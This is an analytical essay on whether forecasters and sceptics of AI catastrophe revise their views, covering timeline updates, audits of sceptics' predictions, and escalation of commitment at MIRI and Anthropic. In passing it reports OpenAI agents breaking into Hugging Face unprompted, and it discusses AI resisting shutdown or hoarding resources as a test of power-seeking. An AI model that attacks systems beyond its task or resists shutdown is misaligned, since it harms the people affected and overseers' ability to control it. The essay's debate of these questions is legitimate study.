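| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, from late 2029 (sooner) | Mid-2030, from early 2032 (sooner) | Faster progress in programming |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (sooner) | January 2030 (sooner) | Two new forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (sooner) | Probably in 2027 (sooner) | METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research |

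Some of these reasons are specific enough for outsiders to dispute. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters explain that they had thought the length of task AI could handle was doubling every five and a half months. After newer models kept up a faster trend, Kokotajlo cut this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also made a second change, which was much more a matter of judgement. He had thought an automated coder would need to manage tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because a new version of Claude had impressed him.

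The August forecast shows how much can depend on such judgements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how many times faster AI makes programmers work, and called this number the uplift. They assumed that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, thought an automated coder would need 20, and guessed a doubling time of five months. The wait is then

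5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. But a METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR believed those figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 and keeping the other guesses, the wait is about 33 months, and the date moves to May 2029. In a note to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters concede that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their numbers. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen some. They also announced that their dates would from then on assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which makes the new dates slightly hard to compare with the old ones.

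The forecasters changed their estimates most in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

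Other well-known people also reacted to METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said AI might take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first but came to think that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. METR's evidence concerns AI that does AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually think the obstacle comes after that, for example because data from other fields is slow to collect, and METR did not study this. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A figure near the bottom of that range would be much less surprising. Someone who revises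 a forecast to fit the middle estimate of one report may be overreacting. That is the opposite of entrenchment, but it could still be bias if they accept alarming news more readily than reassuring news.

The record from 2025 is some evidence against that. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates years later, although this was awkward for people known for a story called "AI 2027", and newspapers reported that an expert had postponed the end of humanity. The forecasters also decided to pay $500 to an outside critic who found mistakes in their model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and raised this to about 75% in July. By August they had acknowledged that some predictions were plainly wrong. China had not merged its AI companies' work into one national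 project, and a survey meant to measure how much the public cared about AI had shown no increase.

Lifland's revision in mid-2024 is less reassuring. He moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035 and later couldn't remember exactly why. He thought it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. They may have had good arguments, or he may simply have drifted towards their opinions. Three years earlier he had deliberately discounted such opinions because he thought people in AI safety lean towards early dates.

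All these revisions concern when AI will reach some level of ability. A later median date means a lower chance of disaster in the next few years, so in 2025 both men became less alarmed in that limited sense, for reasons they published. It is harder to find named people who have lowered their estimates of the overall risk. Some concerned participants in the 2023 project lowered theirs because political and public attention was growing, a reason that does not weaken any of the arguments about superintelligence.

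If extra years improve the chance of solving alignment, a forecaster who moves a predicted date three years later should also lower their overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe a little. The AI Futures Project's list contains dates but no matching series of risk estimates, so it can't show whether Kokotajlo or Lifland made that adjustment.

### After the disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared it to an expert with a doctorate. Many users thought it was a step backwards in everyday use. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

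That December *MIT Technology Review* published a set of interviews about the episode, introduced in the newsletter post *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. The reporter spoke to 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety and found them as committed as before. Most said they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year earlier, and some were relieved. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But they regarded talk of an AI bubble as a minor obstacle. Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that people used to expect AGI in many decades and now mostly expected it within about twenty years. She thought many people should be working on the problem even if AGI were thirty years away.

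The record mostly supports the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe were never about the date. People might also say this after getting the date wrong, and experts in Tetlock's study often defended failed forecasts on grounds of timing. But MIRI and others were warning about superintelligence when hardly anyone expected it soon, and Kokotajlo had been following the subject for about five years in 2018, when his median for AGI was around 2070. Dates do affect what people who give these warnings want done, however. Lifland and colleagues demand an urgent slowdown because they expect AI to outdo human researchers in 2027, and they could hardly have made the same demand with a median of 2070.

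Events in 2026 supported the interviewees' view of GPT-5. Progress in programming sped up within months, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Krishnan's verdict was therefore premature. The people warning of catastrophe were also slightly wrong, since many had just moved their dates later, a change that 2026 would reverse. This record doesn't test whether they are right about the danger.

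### A proposal to reconsider in 2028

In June 2025 a long-standing member of LessWrong, the rationalists' main online forum, posted *Consider chilling out in 2028*. The post proposes that the community pause and seriously rethink its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as in 2025. The author accepted that AI could be a real danger, had ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and didn't want anybody to stop yet.

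The author worried that the community's fear resembled a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise for ever. The end would seem nearer each year without arriving. The author suggested an emotional cause. Some people may carry distress from infancy that they can't put into words, and it affects how they see the world. When others agree that the future is horrifying, these people feel briefly understood but not comforted, so they describe it in even darker terms. The author offered this only as an example of what might be happening, and admitted that it would be hard to disprove.

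A more practical complaint was that the community had spent two decades trying to frighten people into giving money, recruiting others or doing research. Fear helps people escape immediate danger, but when the danger is slow, it exhausts them long before they are safe. The author had seen burnout, deceit and contempt for outsiders, and suspected that some of the community's efforts had sped AI up. The community lacked a shared picture of a good future to work towards.

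The main objection was to the choice of 2028. One commenter wrote that most people with fairly early forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so 2028 made no sense under about 80% of the registered predictions. Another pointed out that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence that superintelligence was further off, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it would be. That commenter would be more reassured if progress came to need ever more computing power, or if better methods arrived slowly even with AI helping to write the code. A third suggested that 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to reassess.

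The author conceded the point about registered predictions but thought the real question was what people would see by 2028 if distress were driving the community's views. The author thought a great deal of suffering and talent might go to waste if nobody had to reconsider for ten years, and doubted that they would reconsider even then. The author also wondered whether "AI 2027" used an early date to scare people. Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the time was that short and now gave even odds by the end of 2028. This agrees with the forecasts he published at the time.

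One commenter had already revised their views in the way the author wanted. Between 2004 and 2007, this person expected superintelligence around 2035 to 2045. By 2018, with nothing like ChatGPT yet in existence, they had given up that forecast. The release of GPT-3.5 in 2022 led them to return to it.

The proposal was a weak precommitment because it specified no concrete event, and people can disagree indefinitely about whether a situation "feels basically like it does today". Past forecasts allow a limited test of the looping-tone idea. If forecasters were only repeating themselves, the wait they predict should stay about the same from year to year. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was almost ten years away in November 2020, four and a half in December 2022, two and a half in January 2025 and nearly five in January 2026. By November 2026 he and his colleagues thought it might be little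 more than a year away. One person's record can't show how a whole community behaves, but these changes look like responses to news.

The objection to 2028 is also much weaker now for these forecasters. They all predict that by January of that year, a leading AI company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones. If that hasn't happened, they will have been wrong about something they predicted only a year or so earlier. The prediction is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down substantially, so it won't be tested if their campaign for such a slowdown succeeds.

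## The public record of people who dismiss AI catastrophe

People who dismiss AI catastrophe have also made public statements with known dates, but most are about what AI can do or whether the companies selling it will survive. Few have published a forecast of how a very powerful AI would behave. Their record is therefore a much better test of the belief that AI is weak than of the belief that people can manage it.

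### Ed Zitron's forecasts

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who runs a public relations firm, argues that the AI industry is a bubble and that its technology has stopped improving. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu compared Zitron's forecasts with what happened. Luu chose Zitron because he had seen him cited more often than any other AI sceptic.

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped some predictions because he thought ChatGPT had misread them. He scored only those whose outcome was already known, and left out any that were unfalsifiable or bound to come true. For example, he excluded Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, even though it was technically correct because OpenAI raised the money.

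Luu had a good reason for this. People often grade forecasters with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a commentator makes ten bold forecasts at 99% and all of them fail, which gives him a score of 0.98. If he also makes ninety forecasts at 99.9% that companies will either pay their bills or run out of money, his average falls to about 0.10. He now appears to be a better forecaster than the person who always says 50%, though his only correct forecasts were trivial.

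In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". He also said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into their products out of desperation. Luu set this against the companies' revenue:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $350 billion | $403 billion | 15% | 23% |
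| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 17% | 18% |

Profits grew at all three as well. A company can be in trouble before its accounts show it, but Zitron had said these companies were already desperate. His evidence about Meta was an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, but most other estimates showed its audience growing.

Other forecasts failed just as clearly. Zitron thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. In 2024 he argued that the performance of AI models had peaked because they would never make fewer false statements than they already did. In January 2026 he still described them as "basically the same as they were a year ago", though by the middle of that year he had admitted limited improvement.

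Zitron also changed how he made predictions. At one point he wrote that attaching dates to them wasn't very useful, and Luu found fewer dated claims after that. Luu suspects the earlier failures were the reason but can't show it. A forecaster who stops giving dates leaves other people no way to find out that he is wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates when events went against them, so their forecasts could still be shown to be wrong again.

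Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski to explain why someone might keep going like this. Zalewski says that audiences reward strong opinions, and that nobody gets invited onto television to say AI has some merit and some hype. A writer who takes a provocative position gets more attention and so takes a stronger one, until the position is "no longer an opinion that can be changed" and has become "an identity, a personal brand". This resembles identity-protective cognition, except that the group is an audience the writer built and may earn a living from.

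Zalewski offers this as an observation, without data. Luu only partly agrees, because the programmer Simon Willison has built a very large readership with measured writing about AI. Zitron instead attributes the hostility he meets to his thoroughness, which he says frustrates people whose work isn't thorough. We also can't infer from a writer's brand whether the brand or the belief came first, because a man who sincerely thinks AI is a fraud would also attract readers who think so.

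The audit has obvious limits. Luu did all the scoring himself, on a day when he had slept four hours, after seeing a screenshot of a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's record. He expects that he made several mistakes, has already corrected one about which OpenAI model Zitron meant, and thinks a team of independent scorers would do better. He also chose Zitron individually, whereas he took the subjects of an earlier audit of futurists from a Wikipedia list, which let him say something about futurists as a group. A different sceptic might have done much better. But the revenue figures are hard to dispute, and Luu would need to have made many scoring errors to change the conclusion that Zitron's forecasts were poor.

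None of this is directly relevant to extinction. Even the financial forecasts have little to do with AI's abilities because, as Luu points out, OpenAI and Anthropic could both go bankrupt and their models would still work.

### Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun

Marcus and LeCun have given more technical reasons for doubting today's AI. In March 2022 Marcus published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", about the method behind nearly all modern AI. He had also noticed that language models couldn't add one trophy to two.

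His most useful list of claims comes from an essay he drafted in the summer of 2025 but left unpublished. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, which Marcus published in 2026, quotes a long passage from it. He wrote that language models failed at counting letters, comparing decimals and following the rules of chess, made things up, and reasoned badly about unfamiliar situations. He thought that expecting all of these problems to be solved within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period ends between the summers of 2027 and 2028, so he may still be right. The forecast was also fairly safe, because it would be correct if even one of the problems remained.

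Later events have undercut two of Marcus's other claims. He was "hard-pressed" to find any field in which language models acted without human intervention, and about a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own. He also wrote that the conversation about the risk from artificial general intelligence becomes relevant only if AI can outcompete human scientists and technologists, and he saw no evidence of that outside menial work such as autocomplete for programmers. By October 2026, Alexander could cite an OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. By Marcus's test, the conversation is now relevant, at least for mathematics.

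Marcus withdrew nothing on the list when he printed it. He says he was right that forecasts of general AI within two or three years were far off, and that the people who made them gave AI companies free publicity. He regrets not saying so sooner. But he has never been as calm about AI as Zitron's readers might be. He wants society to work much harder on safety and thinks that even ten or twenty years would not be long to prepare. His main objection to predictions of extinction is that nobody has properly argued that every human would die, and this doesn't depend on any item on the list.

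In December 2024 Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on ten difficult tasks, including writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. The bet is a model of how to make a disagreement testable, but we can infer little from the odds about how confident Marcus is, because anyone in his position should take the bet if they think the chance of winning is above 2,000/22,000, or about 9%, while Brundage would need to be more than 91% sure.

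LeCun made an unusually precise argument in 2023. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models were doomed without a thorough redesign.

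The arithmetic is right, but METR's measurements show that models have since become much better at long tasks. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but developers have trained models to work through problems at length, run their own code and correct it when it fails. A defender of LeCun could call that the redesign he asked for. Even so, people who took his slide as a reason to expect little from language models were badly misled.

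An earlier example of LeCun's failed more quickly. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no language model would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody writes such things down. By 2023 language models could easily answer what happens to the object. LeCun still thinks language models are a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence, and AMI Labs is building systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

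However, the weakness of AI was never LeCun's only argument. In a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals want to survive and dominate because they evolved to, and that AI would have no such drives unless somebody put them there. The proofs and programs that AI has produced since then do not refute this argument.

### Steven Pinker's case against doom

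Pinker's long essay of November 2026 belongs mostly to the second form of the dismissive view. In his subtitle he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and he supports the first. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter to both men, Robbins (2026) observes that they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. They disagree about what kind of thing an intelligent machine is.

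Pinker thinks of intelligence as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. In his view, people alarmed about AI treat intelligence as a quantity that can be increased from the level of a mouse to that of a human and then to omniscience. He adds that no mechanism, however clever, can learn about the world without observing it and doing experiments.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever intelligence is. Psychologists have found that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals. AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He says that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a convincing reason to think it will do so just below human ability.

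Alexander is more convincing here. Pinker's point about experiments is sound, but it is a reason to expect AI to advance slowly in fields where experiments take time, such as medicine or engineering, and doesn't limit how far AI can go. An AI also doesn't need to be good at everything to be dangerous, since superb skill at hacking and virology would be enough.

Pinker also criticizes numerical estimates of the risk. He points out that Alexander's probability of human extinction is higher than the betting odds on Marco Rubio becoming the Republican candidate for president in 2028. According to Robbins, he calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced an interview with Pinker by asking where these precise-sounding odds come from. It's a fair question, since gamblers can look at past elections but nobody has a record of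 past superintelligences. But the same ignorance counts against Pinker's own claim in September that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", which also implies a probability, and a very low one. Because he gives no figure, nobody can check whether he considers the scenarios more likely now than he did in 2018.

His argument about motives goes back at least ten years. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as saying that people who fear AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He wrote that being clever means finding ways to reach a goal, and that the goal comes from somewhere else. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces a later passage in which he wrote that a machine that turned people into paperclips because someone had asked for paperclips would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would build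 one and put it in charge. He said explicitly that this applied to more powerful systems as well as existing ones.

So Pinker was already making this argument before AI became impressive. But it doesn't answer the many people who fear AI partly because they agree that intelligence and goals are separate. If they are right about instrumental convergence, a machine could resist being switched off without any love of power. According to LeCun, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while doing what people had asked of them. If so, the attack required neither stupidity nor a will to dominate. Pinker could answer that this was an engineering failure, which people can fix.

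Pinker also doubted that AI would improve much. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described Pinker in 2022 as one of several people more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Alexander, who is not a neutral source, has collected other examples. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." By METR's measure, it has improved exponentially. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him complaining that discussions of the danger were "unmoored" from real AI and built on long chains of dubious assumptions.

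That complaint has some force. If an argument needs five separate steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 33% chance. But AI has since become much more like the machines in those discussions, so at least one of the assumptions looks less dubious than it did.

It isn't obvious what Pinker should count as evidence against his view. Humanity's survival so far can't settle the question. In *We’re told to fear robots. But why do we think they’ll turn on us?*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book, he mocks pessimists who compare humanity to a man who falls off a roof and says "so far so good" as he passes each floor. The joke is unfair to pessimists who have evidence of danger, but Pinker is right that a comparison isn't evidence. His argument about motives suggests a better test. If powerful AI doesn't tend to seek power unless people build that tendency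 in, then models should not become more likely to resist shutdown or hoard resources, unprompted and across many tasks, as they become more capable. If they did, and several rounds of repairs failed to stop it, he should become more worried. In September he wrote that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and this could be one.

### When the reason for dismissing the risk changes

Williams tries to identify what a sceptic can still defend after so many capability claims have failed. His position, which he calls responsible AI scepticism, gives up the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that merely recombine text they have seen. It also gives up confident predictions that deep learning will soon stop working, and the assumption that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce.

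Responsible sceptics still doubt the speed and scale of the predicted AI transformation. Williams starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and few claims are more extraordinary than the claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years. He counts Pinker and Narayanan as responsible sceptics, though Alexander would probably exclude Pinker because of Pinker's comments about earlier models.

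Williams describes the view he doubts as three claims: AI will soon speed up its own development, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world almost at once. None of them says that AI will cause a catastrophe, so a sceptic could accept that all three are directionally right and still think the danger is small. But she could no longer dismiss the question as pointless, and Williams thinks the mere possibility that those who are alarmed are right should weigh heavily when societies decide what to do.

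A little arithmetic shows what she owes the rest of us. Her probability of catastrophe is roughly

P(AI becomes very powerful) × P(catastrophe, if it does).

Suppose that in 2022 she put the first probability at 10% and the second at 5%, so her estimate of the risk was 0.5%. After watching AI for four years, she raises the first to 80%. If she has learned nothing new about the second, her estimate should now be 4%, eight times as high. She can still reasonably call the risk small. But if her estimate is still 0.5%, the second probability must have fallen from 5% to about 0.6%, and she should be able to say what she learned about powerful AI that reassured her so much.

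She might have a good answer. Perhaps she expected making chatbots friendly to be much harder than it was, which is close to what the founders of Mechanize argue. Or she may always have thought powerful AI was likely, and so had little to revise. But if she has only found a new argument for her old number, Kelly's warning about replacement reasons applies, because her first opinion probably influenced her search.

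Someone who has two arguments against AI catastrophe should become less confident when one of them fails, even if she held the other all along, as LeCun and Pinker could say they did. She can reasonably stay as confident as before only if the failed argument never contributed to her confidence.

Some sceptics, whether or not they are right about AI, make clear which belief would have to change for them to take catastrophe seriously. Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), began *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers* by admitting that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. For that reason, he regards worrying about intelligent AI as a distraction at best and a cynical marketing ploy at worst.

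The best-known arguments for dismissing AI catastrophe can change without any sceptic changing their mind. Ten years ago the best-known sceptics may have been people who thought AI was weak, and today they may be people who think it is manageable. This could happen if the first group stopped talking and journalists started interviewing the second. Accusing sceptics of switching reasons is justified only when the same person can be shown to have made both arguments with the same confidence.

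### Sceptics who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and has studied the mind since the 1970s, was another of the people Aaronson described as more impressed by GPT-3's blunders. Hofstadter published some of them in *The Economist* in June 2022. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 had answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about.

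A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, which he found traumatic. He had assumed that machines were so far from human intelligence that he would never need to worry about them. But they had since mastered one thing after another that he had expected to remain human for a very long time, and now they could use language. He thought they might soon far surpass people. He didn't know whether they would destroy humanity, but he found it conceivable.

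Hofstadter's reasons for changing his mind were almost entirely about capability. He offered no new theory of what goals machines would have, as we would expect from the arithmetic for someone whose calm had rested on the first number. He changed his mind despite decades of work and a famous book, just as Hinton and Bengio had despite their long careers. We can't infer from three famous converts how often people in their position change their minds, because newspapers don't report on professors whose views stay the same.

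*The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* describes the habits of thought that misled another former doubter. He had trusted established institutions to notice when something enormous was about to happen, but came to think that they are bad at this, as with COVID, and may have little incentive to be good at it. He had also dismissed as frivolous any argument that needed several leaps of imagination, a habit he considers common in universities. Pinker objected in much the same way to chains of dubious assumptions in 2023.

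He credits the people who took AI seriously with being open to the idea that it might be a very big deal, rather than with a single correct forecast. They disagreed about the details, but some chose careers based on that idea. Chris Olah, for example, studied what happens inside neural networks and helped to found Anthropic. These successes were picked out afterwards, and the comparison leaves out people who made equally bold bets on technologies that came to nothing. They are also successes at predicting that AI would matter, so a reader could accept all his lessons, stop laughing at futurists, and still want a separate argument before believing that AI will kill everyone.

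## Careers and organisations built on a view of AI risk

Hofstadter could tell people that his beliefs about AI were collapsing simply by giving an interview. An organisation has employees, donors or lenders, and a stated purpose, and it can continue a plan that many of its own people no longer believe in. Management researchers have studied how this happens, mostly in projects that lost a lot of money.

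### A nuclear plant that never opened

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, with an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the company then gave up the plant without ever opening it. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, used the case to develop a theory of why organisations persist. They drew on four kinds of cause:

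- project causes, such as a high cost of stopping or setbacks that look temporary
- psychological causes, chiefly a manager's need to justify her own earlier decision
- social causes, such as the fear of losing face in front of colleagues or rivals
- structural causes, meaning the jobs, budgets, alliances and sense of purpose that come to depend on the project.

An organisation usually begins a project because it looks profitable. When the results turn bad, pride and reputation help keep it going, and eventually so much of the organisation depends on the project that stopping it would itself be a crisis.

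Much of Shoreham's cost came from causes other than pride. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*, new regulations forced the builders to tear out parts already installed, and suppliers delivered late. The company said that interest on loans made up more than a third of the cost, and that it could not pass this interest on to its customers at the time. It can also be sensible to finish a project that should never have been started. If a nearly complete plant needs another $300 million and will then earn $1 billion, its owner should finish it.

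The company stopped because continuing had become dangerous for it and the state had made stopping affordable, not because someone persuaded it that the plant was a mistake. The state had threatened to take over the company. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, the company agreed to hand the $5.3 billion plant to the state for $1 and to pay more than $400 million to decommission it. In return, the state guaranteed 5% electricity rate rises in each of the next three years.

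The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that competing interests probably explain most large organisational failures of this kind better than psychology does. Its main example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which the British government privately regarded as a commercial disaster. The project continued because at every stage some group of politicians and officials had an interest in continuing it. An organisation's persistence is therefore weak evidence of what its members believe.

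### New managers and old loans

Replacing people sometimes ends an escalating commitment when persuasion doesn't. The best-known example is the study of California banks that Beshears and Milkman describe, *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), which found that banks gave up on problem loans more readily after senior managers left. However, the departures may not explain this, since a board that has already decided to clean up may bring in new managers to do it.

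Indian banks offer a cleaner test, because the heads of government-controlled banks retire at a fixed age regardless of the bank's performance. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, 2018) found that incoming heads set aside more for future bad loans and lent less, after which the banks' share prices fell. The paper's explanation is that a bank's risks are hard to see and can change quickly, so a newcomer who knows little about them acts cautiously.

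*Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) examines Indian banks during the global financial crisis, when the regulator let them restructure loans without classifying them as bad. Eleven of the 27 government-controlled banks changed heads during the crisis because of a retirement rule. According to *Lending in a crisis*, a summary from the Indian School of Business, a long-serving head could use the regulator's leniency to keep insolvent borrowers afloat and protect her record. A new head had nothing to gain by waiting, since the losses would arrive during her own term.

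Both explanations concern what managers know and what they stand to lose, so neither requires a manager who can't admit a mistake to herself. The new managers weren't necessarily right, since an overly cautious newcomer may turn away good borrowers.

Something similar happens in science. In a 2019 paper, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, scientists who had never worked with the dead person published about 8% more in that person's field, and their papers were unusually likely to become influential. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field, even if the leader did nothing to keep them away.

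Replacing decision-makers has limits, however. Meyer (2013), in *The psychology of project termination*, notes that it removes the need for self-justification but only partly addresses the social and structural causes of escalation, and leaves in place those that lie in the project itself. The Long Island Lighting Company got a new chairman in 1984 but kept seeking a licence for Shoreham for several more years. In a study of a working organisation, *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon found only conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. People may also work around such rules. In *Banking on commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that escalation fell when a bank increased monitoring and changed who made its lending decisions, but that some staff resisted downgrading risky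 borrowers.

A new bank manager has no particular reason to favour her predecessor's loans, but people who join an organisation devoted to AI risk usually share its view before they arrive. Replacing the entire staff might therefore leave that view unchanged.

### MIRI gives up its research but not its fears

MIRI began in 2000, under another name, with almost the opposite of its present aim. Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible. In 2001 he concluded that a superintelligence might not be friendly unless somebody worked out how to make it so, and he told the organisation's main donor, who had been funding the effort to build one quickly.

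MIRI then spent most of two decades on mathematical research into alignment. At the end of 2020 it announced that the research directions it had pursued since 2017 had made little progress, and by 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. In its communications strategy for that year, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

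MIRI's leaders had chosen their research themselves, had put much of their working lives into it, and had seen it go badly. Psychologists who study escalation would have predicted that they would continue, but they stopped without waiting for successors to do it. This is good evidence that they can abandon a failing plan.

MIRI's change of strategy is much stronger evidence that it could abandon a strategy than that it could abandon its belief in the danger, because the failure of its research supported that belief. Someone who thinks a superintelligence will kill everyone unless researchers solve alignment should become more worried when their own attempt to solve it fails. MIRI's flexibility about strategy therefore doesn't settle whether its belief in the danger is entrenched.

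One critic of the strategy argued that the reasons for the belief had changed as well. In this account, Yudkowsky once expected a small group to write a program that would improve itself, and he dismissed the neural networks that modern AI relies on. MIRI's early thought experiments featured machines that granted wishes so literally that the results were disastrous, whereas chatbots mostly do what people mean. If the critic is right, MIRI stayed confident after several of its original reasons no longer held, and Kelly advises people to become less sure in that situation. But old writings are easy to misread. Another commenter made a similar claim about the self-improving program and then retracted it, unsure of having interpreted the early texts correctly.

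The change of strategy has also altered what MIRI stands to lose if alignment turns out to be easier than it feared. For a research institute, that discovery would be a success, but it would leave a campaign to shut down AI without a purpose and its staff without jobs. In Ross and Staw's terms, the structural causes of persistence are stronger now than when MIRI mainly did mathematics.

The social causes may be stronger too. For its first few communications posts, MIRI wanted people who wrote well, kept to valid arguments and were "aligned with MIRI's perspective". This is normal for a campaign, as a cancer charity wouldn't hire press officers who doubt that smoking is harmful, but it means MIRI can't count on newcomers to notice a mistake. MIRI partly allows for this in its strategy, where it says it should keep talking to highly technical audiences as a way of "putting ourselves on trial",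 because only they can hold it to a high standard. How well that works depends on whether MIRI says beforehand what would show that it is wrong, and its critics complain that it has not.

### Anthropic's bet on the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. They reasoned that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. Such a company can study the most capable models and may persuade rivals and governments to adopt its precautions.

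Anthropic's belief that building frontier AI helps is about strategy, and someone could reject it while agreeing with everything Anthropic says about the danger, as MIRI roughly does. If Anthropic is entrenched, it is most likely entrenched in this belief.

All four of Ross and Staw's causes would make that belief hard to give up. The product sells, unlike Shoreham's. The founders chose the plan themselves and defended it to friends who thought it reckless. Investors have paid for growth, many employees own shares, and without frontier models the company would have no obvious reason to exist. We should therefore expect Anthropic to keep going whether or not the thesis is right, so its persistence gives outsiders almost no evidence either way.

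In September 2023, Anthropic tried to constrain its future decisions by publishing a policy that committed it to pause training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. This was a precommitment of the kind Kristal and Dorison studied, with a fairly specific trigger and a definite action. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar safety policies within a year, which is the sort of influence Anthropic's founders had hoped for.

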